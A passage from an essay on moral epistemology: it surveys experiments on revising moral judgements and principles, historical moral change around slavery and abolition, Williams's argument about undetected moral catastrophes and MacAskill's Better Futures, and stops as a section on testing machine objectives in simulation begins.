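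Such wavering alone leaves verdicts with plenty of value as evidence. Suppose everyone has a settled view and gives the opposite answer by accident with the same probability each time. A switching rate of 14 per cent then implies an accident rate of about 7.6 per cent, because 2 × 0.076 × 0.924 ≈ 0.14. If the settled views were all correct, people would reject unacceptable outcomes about twelve times as often as acceptable ones. In the earlier example, where the value premise had a probability of 0.8 and the factual assumption 0.9, a ratio above six was enough to make the value premise more likely false than true. But asking people twice can't detect a mistake they make both times, and a bias they all share would reduce the value of their verdicts more than wavering does.

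Rehren expected judgements of general moral statements to be more stable than judgements about dilemmas. He compared his results with another group's data on 127 people who had rated general statements, for example that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing. Between 13 and 20 per cent reversed their answers over two and a half years, depending on the type of statement, and between 10 and 15 per cent did so over the following year. Rehren concludes that the two kinds of judgement are about equally stable. But two and a half years is about 130 times as long as the interval in his own study, so either judgements of general statements are more stable than judgements about dilemmas, or most reversals are accidents that don't accumulate with time.

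### A semester of moral philosophy

A few minutes with a list of reasons may not be enough to change people's minds. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) followed 137 Princeton students through an introductory course in moral philosophy and compared them with 62 students who didn't take it. At the start and end of the semester, the students rated practices such as eating meat, abortion and withholding reparations for slavery on a seven-point scale. They also rated how much each judgement depended on intuition and how much on deliberation.

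The philosophy students changed their views by 0.26 points more than the others. They also came to rely 0.58 points more on deliberation and 0.23 points less on intuition. The course didn't reach two of the fourteen topics, seatbelt laws and vaccine mandates, and views on those didn't change, which suggests that the content of the course mattered. Students chose whether to enrol, so the two groups may have differed in some other way that explains the result, but their similar answers at the start make this less likely.

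Only the fall in reliance on intuition predicted which students changed their views. Greater reliance on deliberation was associated with more confidence instead. Oktar and colleagues infer that arguments change moral views mainly by making people distrust their intuitions, which is how Singer hoped philosophy would work. But the link is weak. A one-point drop in reliance on intuition was associated with about 0.04 points more change in view, so the average drop of 0.23 accounts for roughly 0.01 of the 0.26-point change in view. The link was stronger among students who initially relied most on intuition, but even a link five times as strong would leave most of the change unexplained. The researchers also had half the philosophy students reflect each week on how intuition can bias people, which made little detectable difference.

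Oktar and colleagues measured how far views moved but not in which direction, so a student who came to accept the death penalty would count the same as one who came to reject it.

Reflection doesn't push everyone towards calculating consequences either. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, the psychologists Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski found that people who thought about reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms. In the surveys on population ethics, by contrast, a prompt to reflect strengthened the preference for the better total. The norms study didn't control which reasons people thought of, so the type of reason may matter more than the amount of reflection.

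### Learning from scripted outcomes

In most of these experiments, nobody finds out what would have happened. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) comes closest to a test by simulation, because participants read what happened after each choice. Across four experiments, 2,328 participants faced realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and a simple weighing of costs and benefits favoured the other. For half of them, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and following the rule always turned out badly, while for the other half, following the rule always turned out well.

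Each person made thirteen choices. In the first experiment, with 387 people, the share who chose the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8 to 68.2 per cent among people for whom it succeeded, and fell from 55.7 to 44.3 per cent among those for whom it failed. The first group then scored a little over half a standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about harming some people to help others.

In the second experiment, participants also divided £200 between two charities, one promoting trials that infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development and the other supporting conventional medical research. People for whom cost-benefit reasoning had succeeded gave the first charity £97.70 on average, and the others gave it £86.73. This effect was only just statistically significant. In the third experiment, which had more than twice as many people, Maier and colleagues detected no effect on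 donations across all participants. They did find one among participants whose choices suggested that they were learning general ways of deciding, not merely whether to act or hold back. In the fourth experiment, such learners still showed the effect about two hours later, in what appeared to be an unrelated study by other researchers.

The participants learned less from the stories than they might have. Maier and colleagues model learning as an estimate of how often each way of deciding turns out well. Someone with no opinion can start as if she had seen one success and one failure for each. If cost-benefit choices then succeed seven times out of seven and rules fail six times out of six, her estimates become 8/9 for cost-benefit choices and 1/8 for rules, so she should strongly prefer cost-benefit reasoning. Yet nearly a third of the participants in that condition still followed the rule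 on the last choice, perhaps because they started with firm opinions or doubted that a researcher's stories were good evidence about life.

Most didn't dismiss the stories, however. 83 per cent said the outcomes were plausible, 67 per cent said the task was informative about the real world, and 61 per cent said the outcomes reflected whether they had made the right decision. The two groups read opposite accounts of how the same world works, and each moved towards the account it had read. At most one of these accounts can be right, so at least one group moved away from the truth, which shows that a simulation can persuade people of what its author builds into it even when that is false.

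It also matters whether participants revised their values or their factual assumptions. Someone who wants the best consequences may still follow a rule because she thinks that people who calculate usually overlook something. When Maier and colleagues presented two new dilemmas, the group that had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed expected better results from it than the other group did, which is a change in a factual assumption. The groups didn't differ in their emotional reactions to harmless imitations of violence, such as firing a prop gun. The questionnaire on harm is harder to interpret. One of its statements stipulates that the harm is necessary to help several others, so how often calculations go wrong shouldn't affect the answer. Participants may have changed a value or doubted the stipulation.

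People also imagine different facts when asked to excuse an act. *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on imagination, discusses experiments in which participants tried to think of circumstances that would justify an airline passenger's refusal to sit next to a Muslim. Some supposed that the Muslim passenger had been rude. Others supposed that he had been threatening, so that the duty to protect people overrode the duty not to discriminate. Participants rarely imagined a world with very different norms. If people respond to an unwelcome simulation in the same way, they will question its facts or add an exception before they reconsider the value.

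### The order of the cases

If a principle rests on verdicts about several cases, the order in which people judge the cases shouldn't affect it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by comparing several hundred professional philosophers with academics from other fields and non-academics. All participants judged pairs of cases, including diverting a trolley and pushing someone into its path.

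People who judged the pushing case first tended to condemn it and then judge diverting the trolley more harshly. People who judged the diverting case first were more likely to approve of diverting the trolley and still condemn the push. Order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked the philosophers about general principles. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. This would explain why pushing might be worse than diverting. Philosophers who had just judged the two acts differently because of the order in which they saw the cases were more likely to endorse the doctrine. Both groups had seen the same cases by then, so they had the same evidence, but they drew different general conclusions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated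 agents can similarly resolve the same conflict in different ways, but the philosophers had years of practice in avoiding this.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. This did not reduce the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or that they had a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

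The findings count against relying on one person's reaction to one sequence of cases, as a philosopher does when she revises a principle alone. They are a weaker objection to conclusions drawn from many people who see the cases in different orders, because the effects of order can then average out.

### Choices that break an axiom

Decision theorists have a similar dispute about axioms, the basic requirements that they think rational choices should meet. The French economist Maurice Allais posed the best-known problem in 1953. In Leonard Savage's version, a lottery has a hundred tickets, and the options pay as follows:

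| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C because the chances of winning are similar and D's prize is much bigger. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. According to the independence axiom, results that are the same under both options shouldn't affect the choice. On the other tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C.

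The popular pair of choices, A over B and D over C, can't both maximise expected utility under any measure of utility, including Bernoulli's logarithm. Let winning nothing have a utility of zero, and let u and v be the utilities of the smaller and larger prizes. Choosing A over B requires u > 0.10v + 0.89u, which simplifies to 0.11u > 0.10v. Choosing D over C requires 0.10v > 0.11u, which contradicts the first inequality.

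Savage, who had made the axiom central to his theory, admitted that he had first been drawn to A and D himself. After laying out the tickets as above, he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais resolved the same conflict between principle and verdict the other way, because he thought the popular choices were reasonable and the axiom was wrong.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had ordinary people choose between gambles and read an argument for the axiom and one against it, then let them choose again. Most of those who had violated the axiom continued to do so.

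Almost half a century later, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a different result by asking about the axioms first. Their participants had a financial incentive to report which of six axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. According to figures in the online appendix, 60 per cent selected all six. On average, participants selected about five axioms but fewer than one of the six control rules, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything. They then chose between lotteries, and when a choice conflicted with an axiom they had selected, they could reconsider. According to the published abstract, "many individuals" revised their choices to fit the axioms. In their 2019 working paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck had said that a majority did, and concluded that most violations in the sample were mistakes.

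Participants in these experiments usually kept the principle and changed their choices, whereas those in the moral experiment by Horne and colleagues revised the principle. One likely reason is that people care less about a choice between two lotteries than about whether a surgeon may kill a patient. The procedure probably also contributed. Slovic and Tversky's participants read a case against the axiom, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's first approved of the axiom in the abstract and then learned that they had broken it. Someone in that position may change her choice to look consistent. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach and a more direct one by Humphrey and Kruse both involve some "education" or "preaching".

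People may also care more about some axioms than others, and Varaine and co-authors set out to examine this in a replication. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* adapts the design to test whether it matters how clearly people can see that the options pay on the same draws, which the table of tickets makes plain. It counts a choice as a mistake if the person breaks an axiom and then revises the choice to fit it. Allais would have objected to that definition, because it would treat a person as having corrected herself even if her first choice was reasonable and she then gave in to a persuasive table.

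### Text, virtual reality and live mice

People can read about a simulated outcome, watch it on a screen or experience it as if it were happening in front of them. In *Affective Basis of Judgment-Behavior Discrepancy in Virtual Experiences of Moral Dilemmas* (2014), Indrajeet Patil and colleagues gave the same participants dilemmas in two separate sessions, one in writing and one in a virtual world on a computer screen. Many who rejected the utilitarian option in the written dilemmas chose it in the virtual world. The size of this discrepancy depended on which session came first.

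Kathryn Francis and colleagues found the same tendency with a virtual version of the footbridge case in *Virtual Morality* (2016). In two studies with different populations, more people pushed the man in the virtual version than called pushing him acceptable in the written one. Participants' hearts also beat faster in the virtual version. This doesn't fit easily with Greene's theory about emotional reactions, because the more arousing version produced more utilitarian choices.

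In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets sat participants in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A timer counted down to what participants believed would be a painful electric shock to the five, and they could press a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock. About 84 per cent pressed the button. In another group, who were only asked what they would do, 66 per cent said they would press it. Participants' answers to written trolley dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button.

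In these experiments, people judge an act when it is described on paper but perform it in the virtual world or the laboratory. The lifelike cases therefore differ from the written ones in what people are asked to do as well as in how real the situation seems. The results don't show that lifelike cases give more accurate verdicts, because someone may press the button in a panic and still think it was wrong.

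The form of a case may also affect what people believe about the facts. *Decisions in moral dilemmas* (Shou and Song, 2017) reports two experiments in which people assigned different probabilities to the outcomes in cases like diverting the trolley and cases like pushing a man off the bridge, and these beliefs were associated with their choices. A virtual bridge may make people more confident that the man's body will stop the trolley, or make the consequences of doing nothing harder to ignore. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking participants in both versions how likely they think each outcome is, then comparing the verdicts of those who give the same answer.

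### Whether a revision is a correction

Nobody in these experiments had an independent way to check which moral answers were true. Nielsen and Rehbeck come closest to identifying errors, because their participants said in advance which standards they wanted to meet. A choice that breaks such a standard is an error by the participant's own criteria, unless she decides that the standard was wrong. Horne and colleagues also asked about the principle first, but their participants resolved the conflict by trusting the principle less, and the researchers had no further standard for judging whether that was an improvement.

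If moral truth is whatever we would endorse after full reflection, a lasting revision is at least some evidence of a correction. It would be better evidence if the revision survived a different order of cases and an equally strong counterexample to the rival principle. A few hours is too short to test whether a revision lasts, because some people change their minds and change them back within a week. Asking people whether they have changed is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?*, participants who considered a moral belief in a difficult practical situation reported more change in their attitudes than those who considered it as a bare claim, but the two groups made similar moral judgements.

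If moral truth is independent of us, persistence helps much less, since a prejudice can also last a lifetime. Researchers can still test the tracing-back step in cases where they know the source of the error. They could give participants a simple model of a town, with a rule for dividing the budget and one deliberate error in the population figures, and count how many blame the rule for a bad result. In another version, the figures would be correct, but the rule would contradict an aim the participants had stated beforehand. People who blamed the rule in both versions would be revising it whether or not it was at fault.

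## False premises that produce no visibly bad outcome

The experimenters in these studies chose cases that would challenge a principle. Outside the laboratory, someone with a false premise may never meet such a case, or may meet one and see nothing wrong with it. Suppose, for example, that the rule that only sons inherit is unjust. Someone who tests the rule by working out what happens to families that follow it will notice the injustice only if four conditions hold.

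1. The simulated case uses the premise. In a family without daughters, the rule never comes into play.
2. The premise changes the result. If a father's debts are larger than his estate, his daughter inherits nothing, but she would have inherited nothing under equal shares either.
3. The simulation displays the changed result. A model that reports only the wealth of each household will not show that a woman living with her brother owns nothing herself.
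4. The people who look find the result bad. If they grew up with the rule, they may see a penniless daughter and think that this is how families work.

Software testers analyse hidden faults in a similar way. In 1992 Jeffrey Voas described a technique for estimating how easily a fault at a given place in a program could escape testing. A test reveals the fault only if it runs the faulty code, the code then corrupts the program's data, and the corrupted data affect the output. The analogy is limited because testers can usually compare the output with a specification. There is no agreed specification of a good society, so it is much harder to be sure that observers will recognise a bad result.

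An acceptable outcome is therefore weak evidence for the premise behind it. Suppose each of the four things has a probability of 0.7 once the ones before it have happened. A single simulation then exposes a false premise with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. Even if true premises always lead to acceptable outcomes, one acceptable outcome should raise the premise's probability only from 0.8 to 0.84. Ten acceptable outcomes from independent simulations would raise it to 0.98. But if all ten simulations leave out the only people the premise harms, the probability stays at 0.8.

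### Scoring an outcome by the premise under test

Imagine a society of 100 people. Ninety have a welfare of 10, and the other ten have a welfare of −20, so their lives are worse than no life at all. The value premise is that only the ninety matter. A programmer who accepts it writes a model that reports their average welfare, which is 10. The average for everyone is

(90 × 10 + 10 × (−20))/100 = 700/100 = 7

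Counting everyone would correct the figure, but an observer might find a society with an average of 7 acceptable too. The observer needs the individual levels to see that ten people live in misery.

The omission matters more when people use the report to choose between policies.

| Policy | Welfare of the 90 | Welfare of the 10 | Reported average | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | 10 | −20 | 10 | 7 |
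| Harsher treatment of the ten | 11 | −40 | 11 | 5.9 |
| Reform | 9 | 5 | 9 | 8.6 |

The reported average ranks the harsher policy first and the reform last, the reverse of the order when everyone is counted. A society that relied on the report would simulate the reform, see a lower score, and conclude that it had tested the idea fairly.

This test is circular because the programmer uses the premise to score the premise's own consequences. The score does not include the welfare of the ten, so their suffering cannot lower it. The same happens whenever a planner chooses the policy that scores highest on some standard and then checks the outcome against that standard. The check cannot favour another policy because no available policy scores higher.

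Circular scoring can still expose a plan that defeats its own purpose. If harsher treatment drives the ten to burn the crops of the ninety, the reported average falls, showing the planner that the policy is a mistake even for the ninety. But finding out whether the ten matter takes a judgement that doesn't rely on the premise, perhaps one from the ten themselves.

People can reason in the same circle without a computer, if the premise has already shaped their sense of what is acceptable.

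### Slavery as its defenders saw it

Defenders of American slavery could describe a slave society in detail because many of them lived in one. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018), the philosopher mentions "endless volumes" in which they claimed that slaves were content. These writers said slaves were treated better than the "wage slaves" of the North, whose employers dismissed them in a recession. British slaveholders in the Caribbean also portrayed the people they held as a contented peasantry.

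Opposition to slavery led some of its defenders to portray it more favorably. Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, describes an old consensus that slavery was a tolerable evil. During the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Protestant activists attacked slavery ever more forcefully, and other Protestants defended it "ever more idealistically".

The claim that slaves were better off than free workers is a factual assumption, and the evidence against it was available at the time. Anderson points out that slaves continuously escaped to the North, while no similar stream of free workers went south to become slaves. A determined defender of slavery could still explain this away. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright attributed running away to a disease he called drapetomania. His diagnosis protected the belief that slavery suited the enslaved by treating their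 own judgment against it as a symptom of illness.

Seeing the outcome at first hand was not always enough either. John Newton, who later wrote the hymn *Amazing Grace*, captained slave ships and tortured and killed captives on his voyages. He was deeply religious and had no scruples about this work. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which summarises a lecture by Anderson, reports that he came to look back on it with horror only later in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade seriously. Newton had more information about the slave trade than any simulation could have given him, but he did not judge it to be wrong at the time.

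Anderson thinks the usual methods of moral philosophy did little to correct such people. Slaveholders and abolitionists both accepted the Golden Rule and human equality before God, but they disagreed about what these required of a slaveholder. Asking a master to imagine himself as a slave did not settle the matter, because he could answer that he would want a kind master. Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists, since many white abolitionists shared authoritarian and racist premises with their opponents. An argument against slavery shook the slaveholder William Henry Brisbane in 1835, but he went on justifying slavery for some time before he became an abolitionist.

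### What changed minds about abolition

British opinion changed quickly. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how large numbers of pamphlets, poems, sermons and images about the slave trade and the plantations spread through the country within a few years. Local groups petitioned Parliament, and people of different classes and religions refused to buy slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the movement for a time, but activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people revived it. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. By the 1830s about a fifth of Britons over fifteen had signed a petition for abolition.

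Some antislavery activity showed Britons outcomes that most of them had never seen. A 1788 print of the slave ship *Brooks* showed captives lying side by side in rows. Anderson puts more weight on what she calls contention, meaning practices that challenge a rule and also interfere with its normal operation. Enslaved people ran away, broke tools, left plantations without a pass and published accounts of their lives. Abolitionists petitioned, criticised lawmakers and boycotted sugar. She says powerful people can ignore an argument but find it harder to ignore people who make life as usual impossible.

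Anderson treats contention as evidence as well as pressure. She holds that moral principles are those that everyone could agree to live by, so slaves who resisted were declaring that they did not accept the regime. But slaveholders also refused to accept abolition, and in the United States they went to war over it. If refusal alone counted against a rule, their refusal would count against abolition. Anderson can answer that slaveholders had already written their wishes into the law, while slaves who resisted were expressing judgments that lawmakers had left out. Those judgments still matter to someone who thinks that moral truth is independent of anyone's agreement, because they reveal how slavery affected the people who knew it best.

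Sincere opponents of slavery could misjudge outcomes too. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet thought that slavery grossly violated people's rights. But he expected immediate emancipation to wreck the economy and ruin slaveholders, so he proposed a process that would have kept most people born into slavery in his day enslaved for decades. Yet he wanted immediate equal rights for women. Anderson attributes the difference to bias and blames Condorcet's poor proposal on slavery on his reliance on imagined outcomes. The charge of bias is plausible, although Condorcet may also have expected women's rights to cause less economic disruption. The objection to his method is weaker, since anyone could have found the inconsistency just by comparing his two proposals.

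### The experiment after emancipation

Emancipation gave people a chance to compare predictions with what happened. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson treats the systems of free labour that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments, and asks what people at the time thought they were testing. She argues that such experiments are more likely to correct bias if everyone affected can help design and interpret them.

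When Britain abolished slavery, Parliament paid the slaveholders £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. From 1834 to 1838, most of the freed people had to work for their former owners as "apprentices", and colonial authorities sent many who resisted to workhouses, where some had to walk a treadmill. Apprentices protested that they were doing the same tasks as before and needed no supervised transition. Antigua had skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone at once, and American abolitionists who visited the island reported that the predicted violence had not occurred.

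The two sides judged the result differently. Jamaica's sugar exports fell after emancipation, which planters took as proof that it had failed. But many freed people wanted to choose their own hours and employers and spend more time with their families, and some left the plantations to farm for themselves. By their standard, part of the fall in exports was a success. An observer who looked only at exports would have made the same mistake as the programmer who reported the average welfare of ninety people. According to Anderson, such disputes over the terms of work were critical in shaping how societies understood freedom.

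This evidence is limited as a guide to how people correct values. Parliament voted for abolition before anyone in Britain's Caribbean colonies had lived under the new system, so experience after emancipation cannot explain the vote. It could only confirm the decision or influence other countries. There are also few cases, and they are connected because people in each country watched what happened in the others.

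Changes in power and circumstance are rival explanations for the change of mind. Industrial growth strengthened groups in Britain that had little stake in slavery, and they might have won without persuading any planters. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown emphasises the American Revolution and its aftermath, which created the conditions for a small group to organise against the slave trade in the late 1780s. He also separates holding a moral view from acting on it. Someone can judge an outcome unacceptable and still do nothing about the practice that causes it. Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he doubts abolition was bound to happen, even as people grew richer and better educated.

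Another problem is that present-day readers call abolition a correction because they already think slavery is wrong. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asks how anyone can make such a claim without taking their current beliefs for granted. Part of her answer is to look at how people reached a conclusion. In medicine, double-blind trials deserve more trust than ordinary impressions because they reduce wishful thinking. Similarly, conclusions that people reach after hearing from the victims of a practice deserve more trust than those its beneficiaries reach alone, although Anderson accepts that they may still be false.

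### Imagined and lived outcomes

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to try different ways of life, which he called experiments of living, so that practice could prove what each was worth. He had been through something like one himself. His father brought him up to work for the reforms of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, and in 1826, at twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all those reforms came about at once. He realised that he would not, and a long depression followed. He was judging a simulated outcome, but he did so after years of living by the theory. Mill continued to regard happiness as the goal of life but gave up the assumption that people can reach it by aiming at it directly.

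The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people use imagination to predict what they will value, and test those predictions by acting. He described deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal" in which people imagine competing courses of action to learn what each would be like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he thought that in making a value judgement, people predict that if they act in a certain way, they will value the consequences.

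The entry's example is a person who loves ice cream but cannot digest lactose. She considers giving it up, taking pills, or buying a lactose-free kind. She works out what each would involve and chooses the lactose-free kind because pills would be a nuisance. Then she has to taste it. If it is horrible, or the pills turn out to be no trouble, she revises her judgement. Dewey thought that people should hold even their best-tested values provisionally, in case further experience counts against them.

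Anderson is more suspicious of simulated deliberation, her term for thinking about an imagined case. People often think hard about an important decision, with all the available information, and still regret it. She argues that simulated deliberation should be even less reliable, because nobody expects to face the imagined case. She criticizes another of Judith Jarvis Thomson's examples, in which "people seeds" drift through windows and grow in carpets. Thomson asks whether a householder who has put up screens may remove a seed that gets in anyway. Anderson replies that if humans reproduced this way, the world would be so different from ours that we have no idea what moral rules would make sense there.

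Her argument is strongest when someone has to predict how they or others would feel, and weaker when the author stipulates everything that matters, as in a comparison of two tax bills. *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation* is more hopeful about thinking alone. It argues that weighing options and imagining oneself in other people's roles has the same virtues as the deliberation Dewey described. But slaveholders who imagined how slaves felt pictured them as content, so imagining oneself in someone's role is a poor substitute for asking them.

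Testing values in practice has a similar weakness if the wrong people judge the results. The encyclopedia sums up Dewey's idea of a value judgement as roughly "try it, you'll like it", and by that test slaveholders could have approved of slavery, since they had tried it and liked it. Dewey therefore asked people to consider the widest consequences for everyone. Because people become attached to their habits and prevailing ideologies represent existing customs as right, as Dewey also recognised, a long trial can make a bad arrangement feel normal.

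### Outcomes too dangerous to try

Some real-world trials would do too much harm. Mill limited his experiments to those that do not injure others, and no one should start a nuclear war to find out whether a theory of deterrence is acceptable. As Dewey saw, imagining an act has the advantage that we can still take it back. Other trials would take too long. We cannot wait until 2200 to ask people whether a discount rate treats them fairly.

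For less extreme cases, small and reversible trials are a compromise. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, recommends sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it. He contrasts them with the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified. It would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and barred later amendments from lifting that ban. He argues that even supporters of slavery should have allowed for the possibility that they were wrong.

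Small trials cannot reveal effects that appear only when everyone takes part. A few households that stop paying taxes save money, but a country where nobody pays cannot fund its courts and roads. For such effects, and for irreversible ones, people have to rely on simulation and on evidence from other places or from history, though each has weaknesses.

### Williams on errors that nobody has noticed

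Williams argues that American society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He uses the term to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing that involves many members of society.

Williams's first reason is that nearly every society has oppressed some group, fought unnecessary wars or tortured prisoners, and he suspects that many of the people responsible sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. He finds it hard to believe that the present generation is the first without such blind spots, especially since its parents grew up taking racial segregation for granted.

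His second reason is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It might be mistaken about abortion, animals, prisons, world poverty or its duties to later generations. Suppose someone considers fifteen practices and is 95 per cent confident of each one that it is not catastrophic. If the fifteen questions are independent, the probability that none of the practices is catastrophic is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. This person can defend every practice and still think it more likely than not that at least one is catastrophic.

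The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Fifteen practices | Chance that at least one is catastrophic |
|---|---|
| Independent, 5% each | 54% |
| 5% each, and no two can both be catastrophic | 75% |
| 5% each, in three independent groups of five that stand or fall together | 14% |
| Independent, 1% each | 14% |

Williams thinks his figures are conservative. He expects a full list to be longer, and he points out that some possible errors exclude each other, since a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But other errors probably go together. Several worries about farming and fishing depend on how much animals matter, and if animals matter very little, all of those worries disappear together. He also doesn't derive the 5 per cent figure from anything.

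One objection to the historical argument is that it uses present-day values to condemn past societies, then concludes that those values are probably wrong. Williams can answer most of this objection by pointing to disagreement. If a hundred societies held incompatible views about who may own whom, most of them were wrong whichever view is correct. He admits that he isn't a historian and that his belief in the sincerity of past wrongdoers is largely an impression. A critic could also say that modern societies are better at finding their errors because they have a free press and let more of the people affected vote. That should lower the estimate, though animals, young children and people not yet born still have no vote.

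Williams addresses his argument to people who believe in objective moral truth. It should also worry those who think moral truth is whatever we would endorse after full reflection, because we have not finished reflecting. It does not apply to someone who thinks a society's current values cannot be mistaken.

Most of the catastrophes Williams suspects are in plain view. Anyone can find out how many pigs Americans slaughter each year (about a hundred million) or how many more people the United States imprisons than it would at the rates of similar countries (at least one and a half million). If these practices are catastrophic, the problem is that most people do not find them bad. One exception is the possibility that each human brain contains a second, subordinate consciousness in one hemisphere, which takes orders from the other and cannot complain. Williams doesn't claim this is true, but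 if it were, no ordinary simulation of society would show the harm.

Williams concludes that a society should try to discover its errors faster and make itself easier to change, by saving resources and keeping its laws flexible. Protecting against each suspected wrong separately would not work, because the precautions conflict. For example, fighting fewer foreign wars may prevent unjust killing, but it may also leave oppressed people without help. Williams is willing to consider large sacrifices for faster progress, including less privacy and less medical care for the dying. These measures would harm identifiable people to help correct a wrong that no one has yet identified, and he accepts that they might later need to be reversed.

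### Futures that seem good

A premise can also do damage by leading people to settle for too little. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) explores this possibility and distinguishes surviving from flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century that would leave the future with almost no value. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe. The paper argues that humanity is closer to the maximum on surviving than on flourishing.

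*No Easy Eutopia* is part of the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), which argues that the best futures are fragile, using ongoing moral catastrophes, a "common-sense utopia", and a model of value as a product of factors. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, compares a near-best future to an uninhabited island that an expedition is trying to reach. The crew are more likely to arrive if the island is large, visible and close, and if they navigate well and steer towards it.

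The product model explains how people could miss most of the possible value without noticing. Suppose the value of a future is the product of ten scores between 0 and 1, for factors such as how free people are and how well they treat animals.

| Scores | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

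A visitor to the society in the bottom row would find nearly everything perfect. If the inhabitants consider the remaining factor unimportant, they will describe their society as a utopia, even though it has a hundredth of the value it could have had. Judging whether an outcome is acceptable will not reveal the loss. People would have to compare their society with a better alternative and recognise that the alternative is better.

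But the size of the loss comes from multiplying the factors, so it depends on how finely one divides them. If one splits a health score of 0.8 into physical and mental health, each scored 0.8, their product is 0.64, though nobody's health has changed. With 206 factors at 0.8, the product is about 10⁻²⁰. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's “Better Futures”*, a critical response, notes that hundreds of factors could bring the expected value down to this level, in which case work on flourishing would be astronomically more important than work on survival. Such an extreme result could equally be a reason to doubt the multiplication.

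According to the same response, the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. All the factors are above zero, so their product is too, yet it is easy to imagine a future with more misery than happiness. Allowing negative scores would not fix the model, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one. Someone who relied on the model might focus on making good futures as good as possible and pay too little attention to preventing terrible ones.

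How much value is lost in a pleasant future that could have been better also depends on a disputed premise about value. Suppose humanity stays on one planet and everyone there flourishes, when it could have settled 100,000 equally happy worlds. On the total view, it has achieved a hundred-thousandth of the possible value. On a view with an upper limit to value, one happy planet may come close to the maximum. People who doubt their intuitions about trillions of lives should be about as unsure how large this loss is as they are about Parfit's repugnant conclusion.

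A *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also warns against assuming that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value would be barren. Our own world, even without any of its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that a great future could. People in a future that fell this far short would still have good reason to be glad of their lives, which makes the missing value harder to notice.

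*Summary of William MacAskill's “Better Futures”* reports that MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is a practical one, that it is much less clear how to improve flourishing than how to improve the chance of survival. He therefore advises against aiming at a narrow picture of the best future and proposes working towards what he calls viatopia, a temporary state of society from which people could guide themselves to a near-best future. Like Williams's flexible society, viatopia would leave room to correct errors that nobody has yet identified. But people who share a false premise could use that freedom to act on it more effectively, unless the institutions they build also expose them to people who would judge the results differently.

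## Testing written objectives for machines in simulation

A computer scientist who trains a machine in a simulated world can change its objective and start again within minutes, whereas a society that has acted on a false premise for a century can't go back and try another. Engineers therefore routinely go through this report's four steps.

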